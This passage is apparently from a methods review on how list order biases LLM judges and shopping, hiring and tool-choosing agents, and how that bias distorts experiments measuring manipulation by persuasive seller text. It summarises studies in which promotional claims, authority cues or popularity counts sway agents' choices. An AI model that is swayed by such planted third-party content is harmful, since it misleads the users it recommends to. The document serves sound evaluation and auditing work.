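The study also reports a position-bias score, which is the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. The scores range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.041. These scores are harder to interpret than the rates of changed verdicts. Without ties, the score could not exceed half the rate of changed verdicts, which for Qwen 3 8B would be about 0.095, since it changed 18.9% of its verdicts. Ties may explain the mismatch, because a judge that often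 declares a tie gives the first slot fewer wins in either order.

Qwen 3 8B also repeated its verdicts almost perfectly when given the same prompt again. An experimenter who checked only for this kind of consistency would have missed the model's sensitivity to order.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 91% of its verdicts after a swap in one study and 12% in the other. Both figures count such changes, so the choice of metric can't explain the gap, which leaves the task and the prompt. Summaries of one article may resemble each other closely, and the eight people who rated these summaries often disagreed. The spread of their votes, measured as entropy, averaged about 63% of the maximum. The prompts also differed, in that Zhang and colleagues allowed only a letter, whereas Norman and colleagues collected written reasoning along with each verdict.

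DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the same summaries, also with a one-letter reply, and changed only 14% of its verdicts, so these conditions alone don't make every model choose by position. Something about Claude Haiku 4.5 must have combined with the task or the prompt. Asking it to explain its choices on the same summaries would help show whether the task or the prompt was responsible.

The two October studies therefore do not contradict each other. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, and asked them to explain their verdicts. Their results are good evidence that position matters little to those judges under that prompt, but weaker evidence about an agent that has to name a product and nothing else.

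Norman and colleagues found wide variation even among judges from early 2026. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 4% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, GPT-5.4 changed 11% and MiniMax M2.7 changed 18%. These rates include chance changes, so they are not directly comparable with the excess. The researchers also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, so the rates do not show how those models judge when they reason at length.

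### Position beside persuasion

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of order with that of persuasive text. Agents chose among five research papers, products or job applicants, with 200 cases of each kind. One option was always narrowly the best. In the shopping cases, the best product met every requirement in the request, while each rival missed one. The researchers either moved a weaker option to the start or end of the list or added persuasive text to it, and measured how often the agent still picked the best option.

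Moving the option changed accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points for all four main models and all three kinds of choice. Persuasive claims often had a much larger effect. A weaker applicant's claim to be recommended by an authority, such as a chief executive, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 83.5% to 41.5%. Claims of large sales for a weaker product lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.0% to 66.5%. But claims that an applicant already had a competing offer did not lower any main model's accuracy.

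This comparison supports the view that text matters more than order, but it isn't quite fair. The persuasive text had a single target, and the researchers chose cues meant to sway an agent. The position test moved one weaker option and did not try the best option in every slot. Accuracy also doesn't capture some effects of order. If the agent switches from one weaker option to another, the sale goes to a different seller but accuracy stays the same.

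### Near-ties

In the two-option model, the 46-point gap that b = 1 produces between equal options shrinks quickly as the merit difference q grows.

| Merit difference q | Share in the first slot | Share in the second slot | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 4 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

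A 4-point gap in an accuracy test could therefore come from either a strong slot preference (b = 1) on questions that are easy for the model or a negligible one (b = 0.08) on options that the model would otherwise choose equally often. The order of two equally good lamps would strongly sway only the model with the strong preference, but an accuracy test cannot distinguish the two models unless the experimenter also knows how much each model favors one option over the other regardless of order.

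The same ambiguity affects comparisons between older and newer models. A model that knows more has a larger q on most exam questions, so its gap shrinks even if b stays the same. Smaller gaps in stronger models may therefore result from better knowledge rather than a weaker slot preference.

The judge data fit this account. Norman and colleagues found that judges that could identify the correct answers on JudgeBench rarely changed their verdicts after the answers swapped positions, while judges that often failed to identify them changed their verdicts frequently.

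| Judge | Agreement with the answer key, JudgeBench | Verdicts changed after a swap, JudgeBench | Verdicts changed after a swap, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 2% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 38% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 25% | 8% |

The size of the position effect depends on how large the difference in merit appears to the model. Two solutions to a hard maths problem are nearly tied for a judge that cannot check them, even though the problem has only one right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 can usually check such solutions. JudgeBench was easier for it than MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and its verdicts were more stable on JudgeBench. Part of this pattern may be chance, since an unsure model may also change its verdict when the order stays the same.

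The typed decision models provide more direct evidence because they give a probability with each verdict. Lukassen and colleagues pooled the order swap with most of the other irrelevant changes they tested, such as adding a claim that most people prefer one answer. These changes reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

Tang and colleagues varied the gap in merit between applicants. When each weaker applicant missed one of three hiring criteria, an inserted command to choose one of them lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.0% to 61.5%. When the weaker applicants missed two criteria, accuracy stayed at 99.0% despite the command.

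But the same experiment is also evidence that not every small position effect is due to an easy choice. With the narrow merit difference, GPT-4o picked the best applicant 85% of the time and the weaker applicant that the researchers later moved 13% of the time. After the move, accuracy rose by half a point and GPT-4o kept the same choice in 99.5% of cases. If the move had added 1 to the weaker applicant's log-odds against the best one, accuracy would have fallen by about 15 points. A sizeable slot preference would therefore have been visible, so GPT-4o probably had little preference between the slots compared there. The same model had an excess of 21 points as a judge of paired answers, which suggests that b depends on the task as well as the model.

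Easy questions can't fully explain the small effects in the 2026 judges either. D1, one of the typed decision models, agreed with the dataset's preferred answer on 75% of pairs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so on 72%. Swapping the answers in these pairs produced an excess of about 13 points for D1 and at most 6 for Qwen3.8-27B. Judges of similar accuracy can thus differ in how much order affects them, and some recent models seem less sensitive to it even when the answers are close.

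Defenders of thinking models can argue that long reasoning also settles near-ties. A model that compares two lamps point by point may notice that one has a longer cable, and then choose that lamp whichever is listed first. In the two-option model, reasoning could help by increasing q or by reducing b directly. When two listings are identical, as in Wang's trials with software tools, there is no difference to find, so reasoning can help only by reducing b.

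The objection is plausible, but these studies give it only indirect support. Li and colleagues switched thinking on and off only for questions with a right answer. Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 judges that wrote explanations, but with long reasoning off or set to low. Tang and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model with a version trained to reason, on choices between options of similar merit, but their comparison did not cover position effects.

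That last comparison also shows that a seller's claim might settle a near-tie. When a weaker product claimed large sales, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 66.5% for the reasoning model and from 82.5% to 66.5% for the ordinary model. A model that uses reasoning to overcome the effect of list order may still base its choice on a seller's claim. In a manipulation test, it would then show a small position effect and a large content effect.

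## How order can make manipulation look stronger than it is

In the earlier example, the two lamps are equally good (q = 0) and the model prefers the first slot (b = 1). A new description that has no effect (t = 0) can then seem to raise a lamp's share by 46 percentage points if the experimenter lists the lamp second with its original text and first with the new text. If the lamp appears equally often in both slots with its original text but always first with the new text, its share rises from 50% to 73%, an apparent gain of 23 points. If it always comes first with both texts, the comparison correctly shows no gain.

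The same mistake makes a real content effect look larger than it is. In the table, b is still 1, and the lamp with the new text always comes first in every design except the balanced one.

| Content effect t | Gain in a balanced design | Apparent gain, original text in both slots equally | Apparent gain, original text always second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 points | 23 points | 46 points |
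| 0.5 | 10 points | 32 points | 55 points |
| 1 | 19 points | 38 points | 61 points |

The exaggeration is proportionally larger for weaker text. The worst design makes the effect look more than five times as large as it is when t = 0.5, and about three times as large when t = 1. Measuring in log-odds doesn't remove the distortion. The difference between the arms in the last column is t + 2b, so a description with no influence (t = 0) would seem to add 2 to the log-odds.

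Buecheler and colleagues compared added sentences by the price premium each was worth, and their GPT-4o results show this inflation. A claim that only a few were left in stock was worth a premium of 1.6% when both orders were used equally, but 6.1% in the trials that listed the product first. The premium for a neutral sentence rose from 2.0% to 7.2%, while the premium for the strongest best-seller claim barely changed, from 21.4% to 22.8%. An audit that always listed the product with the added sentence first would therefore have credited the weakest sentences with most of the benefit of that position.

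### How the slot comes to differ

Researchers usually give the treated item a better position by accident, often when they add a new item to an existing list. Suppose an experimenter adds an eighth lamp, with promotional text, to the top of a page of seven. If all eight are equally good, each should sell in 12.5% of trials. But if the first slot has an advantage of 1 in log-odds over every other slot, as it has over the second when b = 1, the new lamp sells in 28%. Even without a second arm, the experimenter could mistake this position effect for an effect of the text by comparing the lamp's share with the 12.5% expected by chance.

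Studies of tool choice run the same risk when they place an edited tool beside the original and compare how often a model uses each. If b = 1 and the edit has no effect, a model would use the first tool 2.7 times as often as the second. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the first of two identical tools more often, so it ran every comparison in both orders.

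The size of the error varies between models. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) asked a panel of models to recommend one of five hotels, listed in random order. On average, a hotel in the first slot did about 2.4 points better than one that rotated through all five slots, so always listing the treated hotel first would have added little error. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first slot's advantage was about 26 points.

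The effect of order can also vary with the length of the list. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers moved towards earlier slots as the number of options grew, although the correct answers did not. The pattern persisted when the researchers numbered the options in reverse. Adding an item at the top could therefore inflate its share of the choices more on a long page than on a short one.

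The best starting slot, however, is sometimes below the top. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved individual films through every slot of a list that a model had to re-rank. Films that poorly matched the user ranked highest when they started a little below the top, and lower when they started first or near the end. Their average final rank varied by about three places depending on the starting slot. Placing a new item first could therefore inflate its apparent appeal in one system and reduce it in another.

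Sorting can also make manipulation look stronger than it is. A shop might list lamps by number of reviews while a researcher tests whether review counts sway the agent. The lamp with the most reviews is then also first on the page, so its sales reflect both its review count and its position. The difference in sales between the top and bottom of the list is a poor guide to how much position contributed, because the lamps also differ in quality.

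*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) compared the citation gap between search positions with the effect of order alone. GPT-5.4 searched the web and answered everyday questions with citations. It cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at the top of the search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. The researchers then replayed the searches and swapped pairs of documents that supported the same fact, leaving everything else unchanged. Putting a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points in the main set of 113 pairs, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 14.9 points. In another 56 pairs, the difference was zero.

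The swaps involved different documents and often moved them by only a few places, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. But search engines tend to put better pages first, which probably explains much of the 42-point gap. An experimenter who subtracted all 42 points to correct for position could wrongly conclude that an effective promotional text did nothing.

Changing only the order of sources can substantially affect how often some models cite them. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) showed models eight web sources for each of 100 commercial questions and varied the order. GPT-5.4 nano, the small model they used to study ChatGPT, cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited it in 57% to 59% of answers, whatever its position. If an experimenter tested a rewritten version of the last source but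 also moved it to the top, a rewrite that had no effect would appear to raise the citation rate by about 18 points with GPT-5.4 nano, and by little or nothing with Gemini. Chen and Koudas recommend that studies of such rewriting randomise the order of sources.

Sponsored listings combine a label with a better position, which can reverse the sign of the label's measured effect. In the two-option model, suppose a "Sponsored" label lowers the lamp's log-odds by 0.2, but the sponsored lamp always comes first, with b = 1. The lamp's share rises to 69%, from 50% in a balanced design without the label, so the label appears to add 19 points. In a balanced design, the same label would lower the lamp's share by about 4 points. Allouah and colleagues avoided this error by randomising the label separately from the slot.

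Finally, an experimenter may write one list and reuse it for every trial. Repetition averages out random changes, such as the 15% of citation decisions that changed when Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical input. But it doesn't remove the effect of the order, so adding trials can make a false result more convincing. With 25 trials per arm, the spurious gain of 23 points has a margin of error of about 26 points, so a careful researcher would not report an effect. With 400 per arm, the margin falls to about 7 points, and the useless description appears to work.

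Testing a technique in one fixed slot can also exaggerate how well it would work in other slots, even when the control uses the same slot. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, added promotional text to the last of ten products in each list. Without the text, these products never reached the model's top five recommendations, because the models largely kept the order in which they received the products. With the best kind of text for each model, the products reached first place in 80.3% of trials on average. The comparison is fair for a product in last place, since its slot did not change. But a product that already wins some trials from a better slot has less room to gain, so we should not expect the same improvement for an average product.

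### The Music Lab replication

Popularity counts are a difficult case because earlier choices can change both the text that later choosers see and the order of the items. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, human participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets, some of which showed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular, especially when the site sorted songs by downloads, which put those with the highest counts at the top.

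Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had an assigned age, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics instead of listening to the songs, and decided whether to recommend each one. Agents acted one after another, and each recommendation added one to the song's count. These counts are the third-party content in the experiment.

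For every model, the researchers ran 17 worlds of three kinds.

| Kind of world | Worlds per model | Agents in each | Counts shown | Order of titles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | No | Random for each agent |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Random for each agent |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Yes | Most recommended first |

To measure how far the counts had changed the outcome, they compared each song's share of recommendations with its share in the independent world, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

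D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of song i in a world with counts, rᵢ is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over all 48 songs. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more.

Position alone can produce such a divergence. For example, a model with b = 1 might choose between two equally good songs in a list that always puts the current leader first. Even if the counts don't affect the model, the leader gets 73% of the choices and stays ahead. The divergence from an even split is 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.5), or about 0.11. An observer who saw only the sorted list might wrongly conclude that the counts had influenced the model.

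Order cannot explain the divergence in the weak-influence worlds, because the researchers shuffled the titles for each agent. A preference for early slots would favour different songs each time, so no song could gain from it systematically. All 13 models still diverged clearly from their independent choices, so the counts themselves influenced them. On average, their divergence was about nine times that of the human participants in the corresponding Music Lab experiment.

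Sorting the list raised the models' average divergence by a further 65%, and every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed an increase. The eight models that did not reason before answering diverged 3.2 times as far as the five that did, compared with 2.4 times when the list was in random order. Position may not explain all of the extra 65%, because the prompt in the strong-influence worlds also told agents that the titles were in order of recommendations, which may have drawn attention to the counts.

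In an appendix, Hashemi and colleagues considered how much of the extra effect could come from position bias. They counted how often agents in the independent world picked a title from each of the 48 slots. Most models spread their picks almost evenly. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred early slots, while human participants preferred them much more strongly, perhaps because few people read all 48 titles.

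If people tend to choose from the top of any list, part of their apparent response to popularity in a sorted list is a response to position. Sorted lists would then overstate how susceptible people are to the counts, relative to models. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure in random order, but only about four times in sorted lists. Since the models' own divergence rose by 65%, human divergence must have risen between three- and fourfold. A strong human preference for early slots would produce such a rise, although the original experiment also switched from a grid to a single column when it sorted the songs.

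Other work on people supports this reading. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), Hogg and Lerman separated the effects of position and social influence in a later experiment and found that position had twice the impact.

The researchers measured the models' position bias without counts on the page, and they acknowledge that the inference assumes displaying counts would not strengthen this bias. If it does, position could account for part of the models' response to sorted lists too, but it still could not explain their response to lists in random order.

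The results for individual models suggest that ordinary position bias is not the whole explanation. In the two models with a visible preference for early slots, the correlation between songs' shares with and without influence was lower in sorted lists than in random order. It fell from 0.31 to 0.12 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.35 to 0.15 in GPT-4o mini. But it fell just as far in Qwen3-Next 80B, from 0.37 to 0.15, even though that model had no such preference.

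Feedback can magnify even a small position bias in a sorted list. All songs begin with no recommendations and in random order, so a song that happens to start near the top may gain an early lead, which then keeps it there. In Gemma 3 4B's sorted worlds, the correlation between the first 30 agents' choices and later popularity was 0.998, compared with 0.79 when the order was random.

Hashemi and colleagues propose listing the least recommended songs first as a direct test. Agents that prefer early slots would then favour unpopular songs, while agents that follow the counts would favour songs further down the list. Until someone runs this test, the weak-influence worlds provide the clearest evidence that models respond to popularity.

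### How a ranking of models can reverse

Inflation affects two models alike only if they have similar slot preferences, so it can mislead an evaluator who is comparing how easily they are manipulated. Suppose model A prefers the first slot (b = 1) and responds weakly to promotional text (t = 0.5), while model B prefers the second slot (b = −1) and responds twice as strongly (t = 1). The two items are otherwise equally good.

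| Design | Measured effect, model A | Measured effect, model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both slots used equally in both arms | +10 points | +19 points |
| New text always first, original text in both slots equally | +32 points | 0 points |
| New text always first, original text always second | +55 points | −23 points |

In the balanced design, B is the more susceptible model. When the new text always comes first, B appears immune because its bias against the first slot exactly cancels the effect of the text. In the last design, the text even seems to make B less likely to choose the item. Someone choosing a shopping agent on this evidence would pick B, the model that sellers can sway more easily. Always listing the new text second would again show B as more susceptible, but with misleading effects of −12 points for A and +38 for B.

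Order can distort a comparison between two models even when both prefer the same position. In an exploratory study by Wang, DeepSeek-V3 chose a tool with a sales-heavy description in 95% of trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 82%, so DeepSeek-V3 appeared more susceptible. When both descriptions were neutral, DeepSeek-V3 picked the first tool 80% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 97%.

An experiment might list a tool second with neutral text and first with sales text. DeepSeek-V3 would choose the tool 20% of the time with neutral text, so its measured gain could not exceed 80 points. GPT-5.4-mini would start at 3% and rise to at least 97%, a gain of 94 points or more, unless the sales text made it less likely to choose the tool. The ranking would reverse even though both models choose the first-listed tool more often. A model that more often chooses the second, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the same study,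 would look less susceptible than it is.

Models often differ in how order affects them. *PerSo* (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two persuaders in random order. Twelve picked the first in 45% to 58% of cases, but Gemma-27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the second in 60% to 65.5%. Among the recent models in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which replied with a single letter, GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B were nearly unaffected by order, while Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed their choice in almost half of the pairs that had a clear winner.

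Correcting a fixed-order experiment by measuring each model's b separately and subtracting its effect is risky, because b can change between tasks and even between runs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, and found that the share of first-slot picks ranged from 11% to 92%. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same test on the same day. In the two-option model, those figures correspond to b values of about −2.1 and almost zero, so a correction based on one run would have been badly wrong for the other.

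## How order can hide manipulation

Order can also hide a real effect. Suppose an experimenter puts a lamp first in the list when it has its original description and second when it has a persuasive new one. A model that prefers the first slot may then pick the lamp no more often with the new description, even if the text sways it. The experimenter can prevent this by using both orders equally often with each description, so that the lamp's average position is the same for both. But even then, the measured effect can be much smaller than the effect the same text would have on a model with no slot preference.

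### Compression towards one half

Suppose a model chooses between two equally good lamps, and a new description adds t = 1 to one lamp's log-odds. If the model has no slot preference, it picks that lamp in 73% of trials, up from 50%, a gain of 23 percentage points.

A model with a strong preference for the first slot, b = 3, picks the rewritten lamp in s(4) = 98% of trials when the lamp comes first and s(−2) = 12% when it comes second, an average of 55%. With the original text, the shares are 95% and 5%, an average of 50%, so the measured gain is only 5 points. The text adds the same amount to the log-odds as before, but the slot already decides most trials. The lamp can gain at most 5 points in the first slot, and it starts so far behind in the second that the text seldom makes up the difference.

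| Slot preference b | Share when first | Share when second | Average | Gain over 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 23 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 19 points |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 11 points |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 5 points |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 2 points |

A preference for the second slot has the same effect on the average. Zhang and colleagues estimated a b of −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries. If the model chose lamps in the same way, it would show a gain of about 1 point.

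In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues prove that under the two-option model, the balanced share always lies between one half and the share the model would give without a slot preference. Averaging over both orders therefore never makes the less attractive item look better, but it does make the preference look weaker. Near a tie, the effect shrinks by a factor of about

1 − D²

where D is the first slot's share minus the second's when the options are equally good. With b = 3, D is about 0.9 and the factor is 0.18. A model that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so only 36% of a small effect remains.

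The researchers tested this formula on published verdicts from 18 model judges. They estimated each judge's slot preference from 594 questions. On 198 other questions, they measured how strongly its verdicts responded to differences in answer quality, first ignoring the slot and then allowing for it. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the ratio of the two measurements closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. These judges were responding to quality rather than a seller's text, but both enter the two-option model in the same way.

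The loss was small for most of these judges. When the researchers averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders, the median judge's measured response was 93% of the value that accounted for position, but Llama-4-Scout's was only 54%. Balancing the order is therefore often enough, but an experimenter can't tell whether it is enough for a particular judge without measuring that judge's slot preference.

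Small imbalances in order make the problem worse. In a calculation by Liu and colleagues, a judge has b = 1 and sees the better answer first in 40% of comparisons instead of half. An analysis that ignores position then estimates the response at 0.53, when the true value is 1. With balanced orders, it would estimate about 0.8.

### Whether the smaller number is wrong

The 5-point gain is accurate for a shop that shows the two lamps in random order to a model with b = 3, where the rewriting wins the seller 5 more sales per 100 visits. It is misleading only as a measure of how strongly the text influences the model, or as a forecast for a model or prompt with a weaker slot preference.

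Whether the overall effect matches the effects in each slot depends on the scale. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* classes differences in percentage points as collapsible, meaning that the effects within subgroups and the overall effect agree. The text adds 2.9 points in the first slot and 7.2 in the second, and the overall gain of 5.1 is their average. Odds ratios, and so differences in log-odds, are not collapsible. The text adds 1 to the log-odds in each slot, but the pooled shares of 50% and 55% differ by only 0.2 in log-odds. *Making apples from oranges* explains that this mismatch occurs even in an ideal randomised trial of any size, whenever the analysis leaves out something that predicts the outcome.

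If the lamps are not equally good, a slot preference can increase the gain in percentage points. Suppose the rewritten lamp starts well behind its rival, with q = −3. Without a slot preference, the new text raises its share from 5% to 12%, a gain of 7 points. With b = 3, being first brings the lamp level with its rival, where the new text changes its share most, and the average gain across the two orders is 12 points. The pooled effect in log-odds is still too small, at about 0.56 instead of 1. A slot preference therefore shrinks the percentage-point gain mainly in near-ties, which researchers usually build when they want a sensitive test.

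### A preference for model-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, ran into this problem when they tested whether language models favour items described by other language models. They used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each item, a model chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model, and saw every pair in both orders. Models chose the products with GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human research assistants.

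Some of the models also favoured the first item. GPT-4 picked the first description in 57% of product trials and 73% of film trials, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 73% of product trials. An earlier version of the paper, *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), reported a rate of about 75% for GPT-4 on products, but based on only 79 valid choices.

The researchers illustrate the danger with a model that picks the first item in 80% of trials, regardless of the text. In the other 20%, it picks the model-written text 90% of the time. Averaged over both orders, the model-written text wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of trials, although the preference could be as high as 90% if the model didn't favor the first item.

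How far the 58% understates the preference for the model-written text depends on how the slot preference works. The imagined model picks that text in 98% of trials when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. A model that weighs slot and text together in every trial would produce the same two shares with a slot preference of b = 2.7 and a text advantage of 1.2, both in log-odds. Without its slot preference, that model would pick the model-written text 77% of the time. We cannot tell from the shares alone whether the underlying preference is 77% or 90%, however many trials we run.

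Laurito and colleagues did not correct for this masking, and argue that a correction could only strengthen their result for some models. They are right about shares above 50%, because a slot preference pulls a balanced share towards 50%, so it cannot raise one to 89%.

The argument offers less support for results in which the models seemed unbiased. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias as the amount by which models' preference for model-written text exceeds people's. For film summaries written by GPT-3.5, people chose the model-written version 57% of the time and models 56%, so the test showed no excess. In the tests that used GPT-4's summaries, three of the five models picked the first film in 68% to 73% of trials. If they did the same with GPT-3.5's, this may have pulled the models' measured preference towards 50% and hidden a modest excess. The human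 figures came from only six assistants per dataset, so chance could also explain the result.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-examined 27 runs from this experiment, with first-slot rates between 11% and 92%. Order decided the choice on 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Dropping those items changed the share of choices that went to model-written text by 15 percentage points on average and by up to 42.

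The main question in the re-analysis is whether models prefer their own writing to that of other models. Llama 3.1 70B at first appeared biased against its own, because it chose its own product descriptions over human ones about 20 points less often than other models chose those same descriptions. But order decided 72% of the items when Llama judged its own text and only 26% when the other models judged it, so order compressed Llama's rate much more than theirs. Among items that each model decided the same way in both orders, Llama chose its own text 2 points more often than the others did. Mixtral 8x22B at first appeared to favor its own text by 12 points, but that preference also vanished.

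The original finding held up, with all five models choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials. Beyond this shared preference, the re-analysis found no clear preference for a model's own text (an estimate of 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6). Its author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on the company's business, but the counts are public.

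### Dropping order-decided pairs

Dropping the pairs that order decided leaves only those in which the model picked the same item in both orders. The share of these in which it picked the item with the third-party text does not estimate the share that a model without a slot preference would give, even though the dropped pairs seem uninformative about the text's effect.

Let x = q + t be the treated item's total advantage in log-odds, and suppose the model makes one independent choice in each order. The odds that it picks the treated item both times, against picking the rival both times, are

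e^(x + b) × e^(x − b) = e^(2x)

The method is attractive because it cancels the slot preference, but it also doubles the log-odds. With x = 1, the treated item wins s(2) = 88% of the retained pairs, compared with 73% if there were no slot preference. The balanced average shrank this effect from 23 points to 5, but this method makes it appear to be 38.

This exaggeration occurs even if the model has no slot preference. With x = 1 and b = 0, the model still picks the same slot twice in 39% of pairs by chance. A high proportion of order-decided pairs is therefore weak evidence of a slot preference unless the choices mostly favour one slot. The best evidence in the re-analysis that order mattered comes from 18 of the 27 runs, where the model-written text won at clearly different rates in the two slots.

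In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked models which of two school texts was easier to understand, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini kept their verdicts in 78% and 80% of pairs, so dropping the pairs where the verdict changed would remove about the same number for each model. In 97% of the pairs where GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed, it had picked whichever text came first. For GPT-5.4-nano the figure was 61%, much closer to the 50% that random variation would produce.

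A model that always gives the same answer to the same page creates a different problem. It picks the same item in both orders only if that item's advantage is larger than the slot preference, so dropping the pairs where its choice changes leaves only the clear-cut ones. Suppose that in 100 pairs of lamps, the model finds the rewritten lamp clearly more attractive in 20 and its rival clearly more attractive in 5. The other 75 are close, and without a slot preference the rewritten lamp would win 45 of them, for a total share of 65%. If the model chooses by slot in all 75 close pairs, averaging over both orders gives 57.5%, while dropping those pairs gives 20 out of 25, or 80%. Dropping them can also understate the share: if the rewritten lamp would have won all 75 without a slot preference, the correct figure is 95%.

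In Brocai and Becker's data, consistent verdicts do come disproportionately from clear-cut pairs. They used teachers' ratings to measure how far apart two texts were. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 9% and 46%. An experimenter who dropped the pairs decided by order would discard nearly all of Gemma's close comparisons, where a small influence such as a seller's wording has the best chance of changing the choice.

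Dropping pairs also undermines the comparison between arms, because the new text can change which pairs are dropped. A lamp might win from only one slot with its original description but from either slot with a rewritten one. The experimenter would then drop the lamp's pair from the original arm but keep it in the new one, so the two arms would contain different lamps. Keeping only the pairs that survive in both arms doesn't solve this, since it removes pairs like this one, in which the text changed the result.

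Another option is to keep order-decided pairs and count them as ties, as *The Assistant's Ideal Self* does in its study of which qualities models would choose to improve in themselves. This avoids the selection problem, but it is the same as averaging over both orders, so the compression remains. The author warns that sensitivity to order pulls a model's scores towards 50%, and Claude-Sonnet-5 was much more sensitive than GPT-5.6-Terra. A comparison of how strongly the two models value honesty would therefore partly reflect this difference in sensitivity.

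It is better to keep every trial, record the slot and estimate the slot's effect on the log-odds scale. In the example with b = 3, the treated item's log-odds are 4 in the first slot and −2 in the second, for an average of 1. The average with the original text is 0, so the difference is the full content effect of 1. Cai and colleagues do the same for model judges by estimating b along with the scores, then leaving it out when calculating preferences. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also recommends modelling the compression rather than removing items.

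This approach gives the right answer only if the effects of slot and text add up on the log-odds scale, and the example of the hidden 77% or 90% shows how much can depend on that assumption. Differences in merit between pairs also shrink a pooled log-odds effect, so an analyst who combines many products has to account for both merit and slot. An analyst can examine these assumptions in the full data, but dropping pairs discards the evidence needed to check them.

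### The cost in trials

Compression also makes an experiment much less likely to detect an effect. Researchers often choose a sample size that gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two shares p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the number of trials in each arm is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

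| Content effect t = 1, equally good items | Difference to detect | Trials per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slot preference | 23 points | about 66 |
| b = 3, slot ignored in the analysis | 5 points | about 1,500 |
| b = 3, analysis stratified by slot | 5 points | about 330 |

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 69 trials in the first case. As Hickey and colleagues note, halving the difference between the arms quadruples the number of trials needed. Here the difference shrinks by a factor of 4.6, so the experiment needs more than 20 times as many. An experimenter who ignored the slot and ran only 66 trials per arm on the model with b = 3 would detect the effect about 9% of the time.

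A stratified analysis compares the arms within each slot and then averages the two differences. It needs fewer trials because much of the variation between trials comes from the slot, which the experimenter already knows. With the original text, the model picks each item about half the time when the slots are pooled, but within a slot it makes the same choice 95% of the time. The variance p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.05, so a 5-point difference is easier to detect.

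Medical researchers see the same benefit when they adjust for patient characteristics that predict the outcome. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* (Kahan, Jairath and colleagues, 2014) reports that such adjustment raised power from 80% to a median of 92.6% in simulations based on 12 outcomes from eight studies. The benefit is larger in the lamp example because the slot predicts the choice so well.

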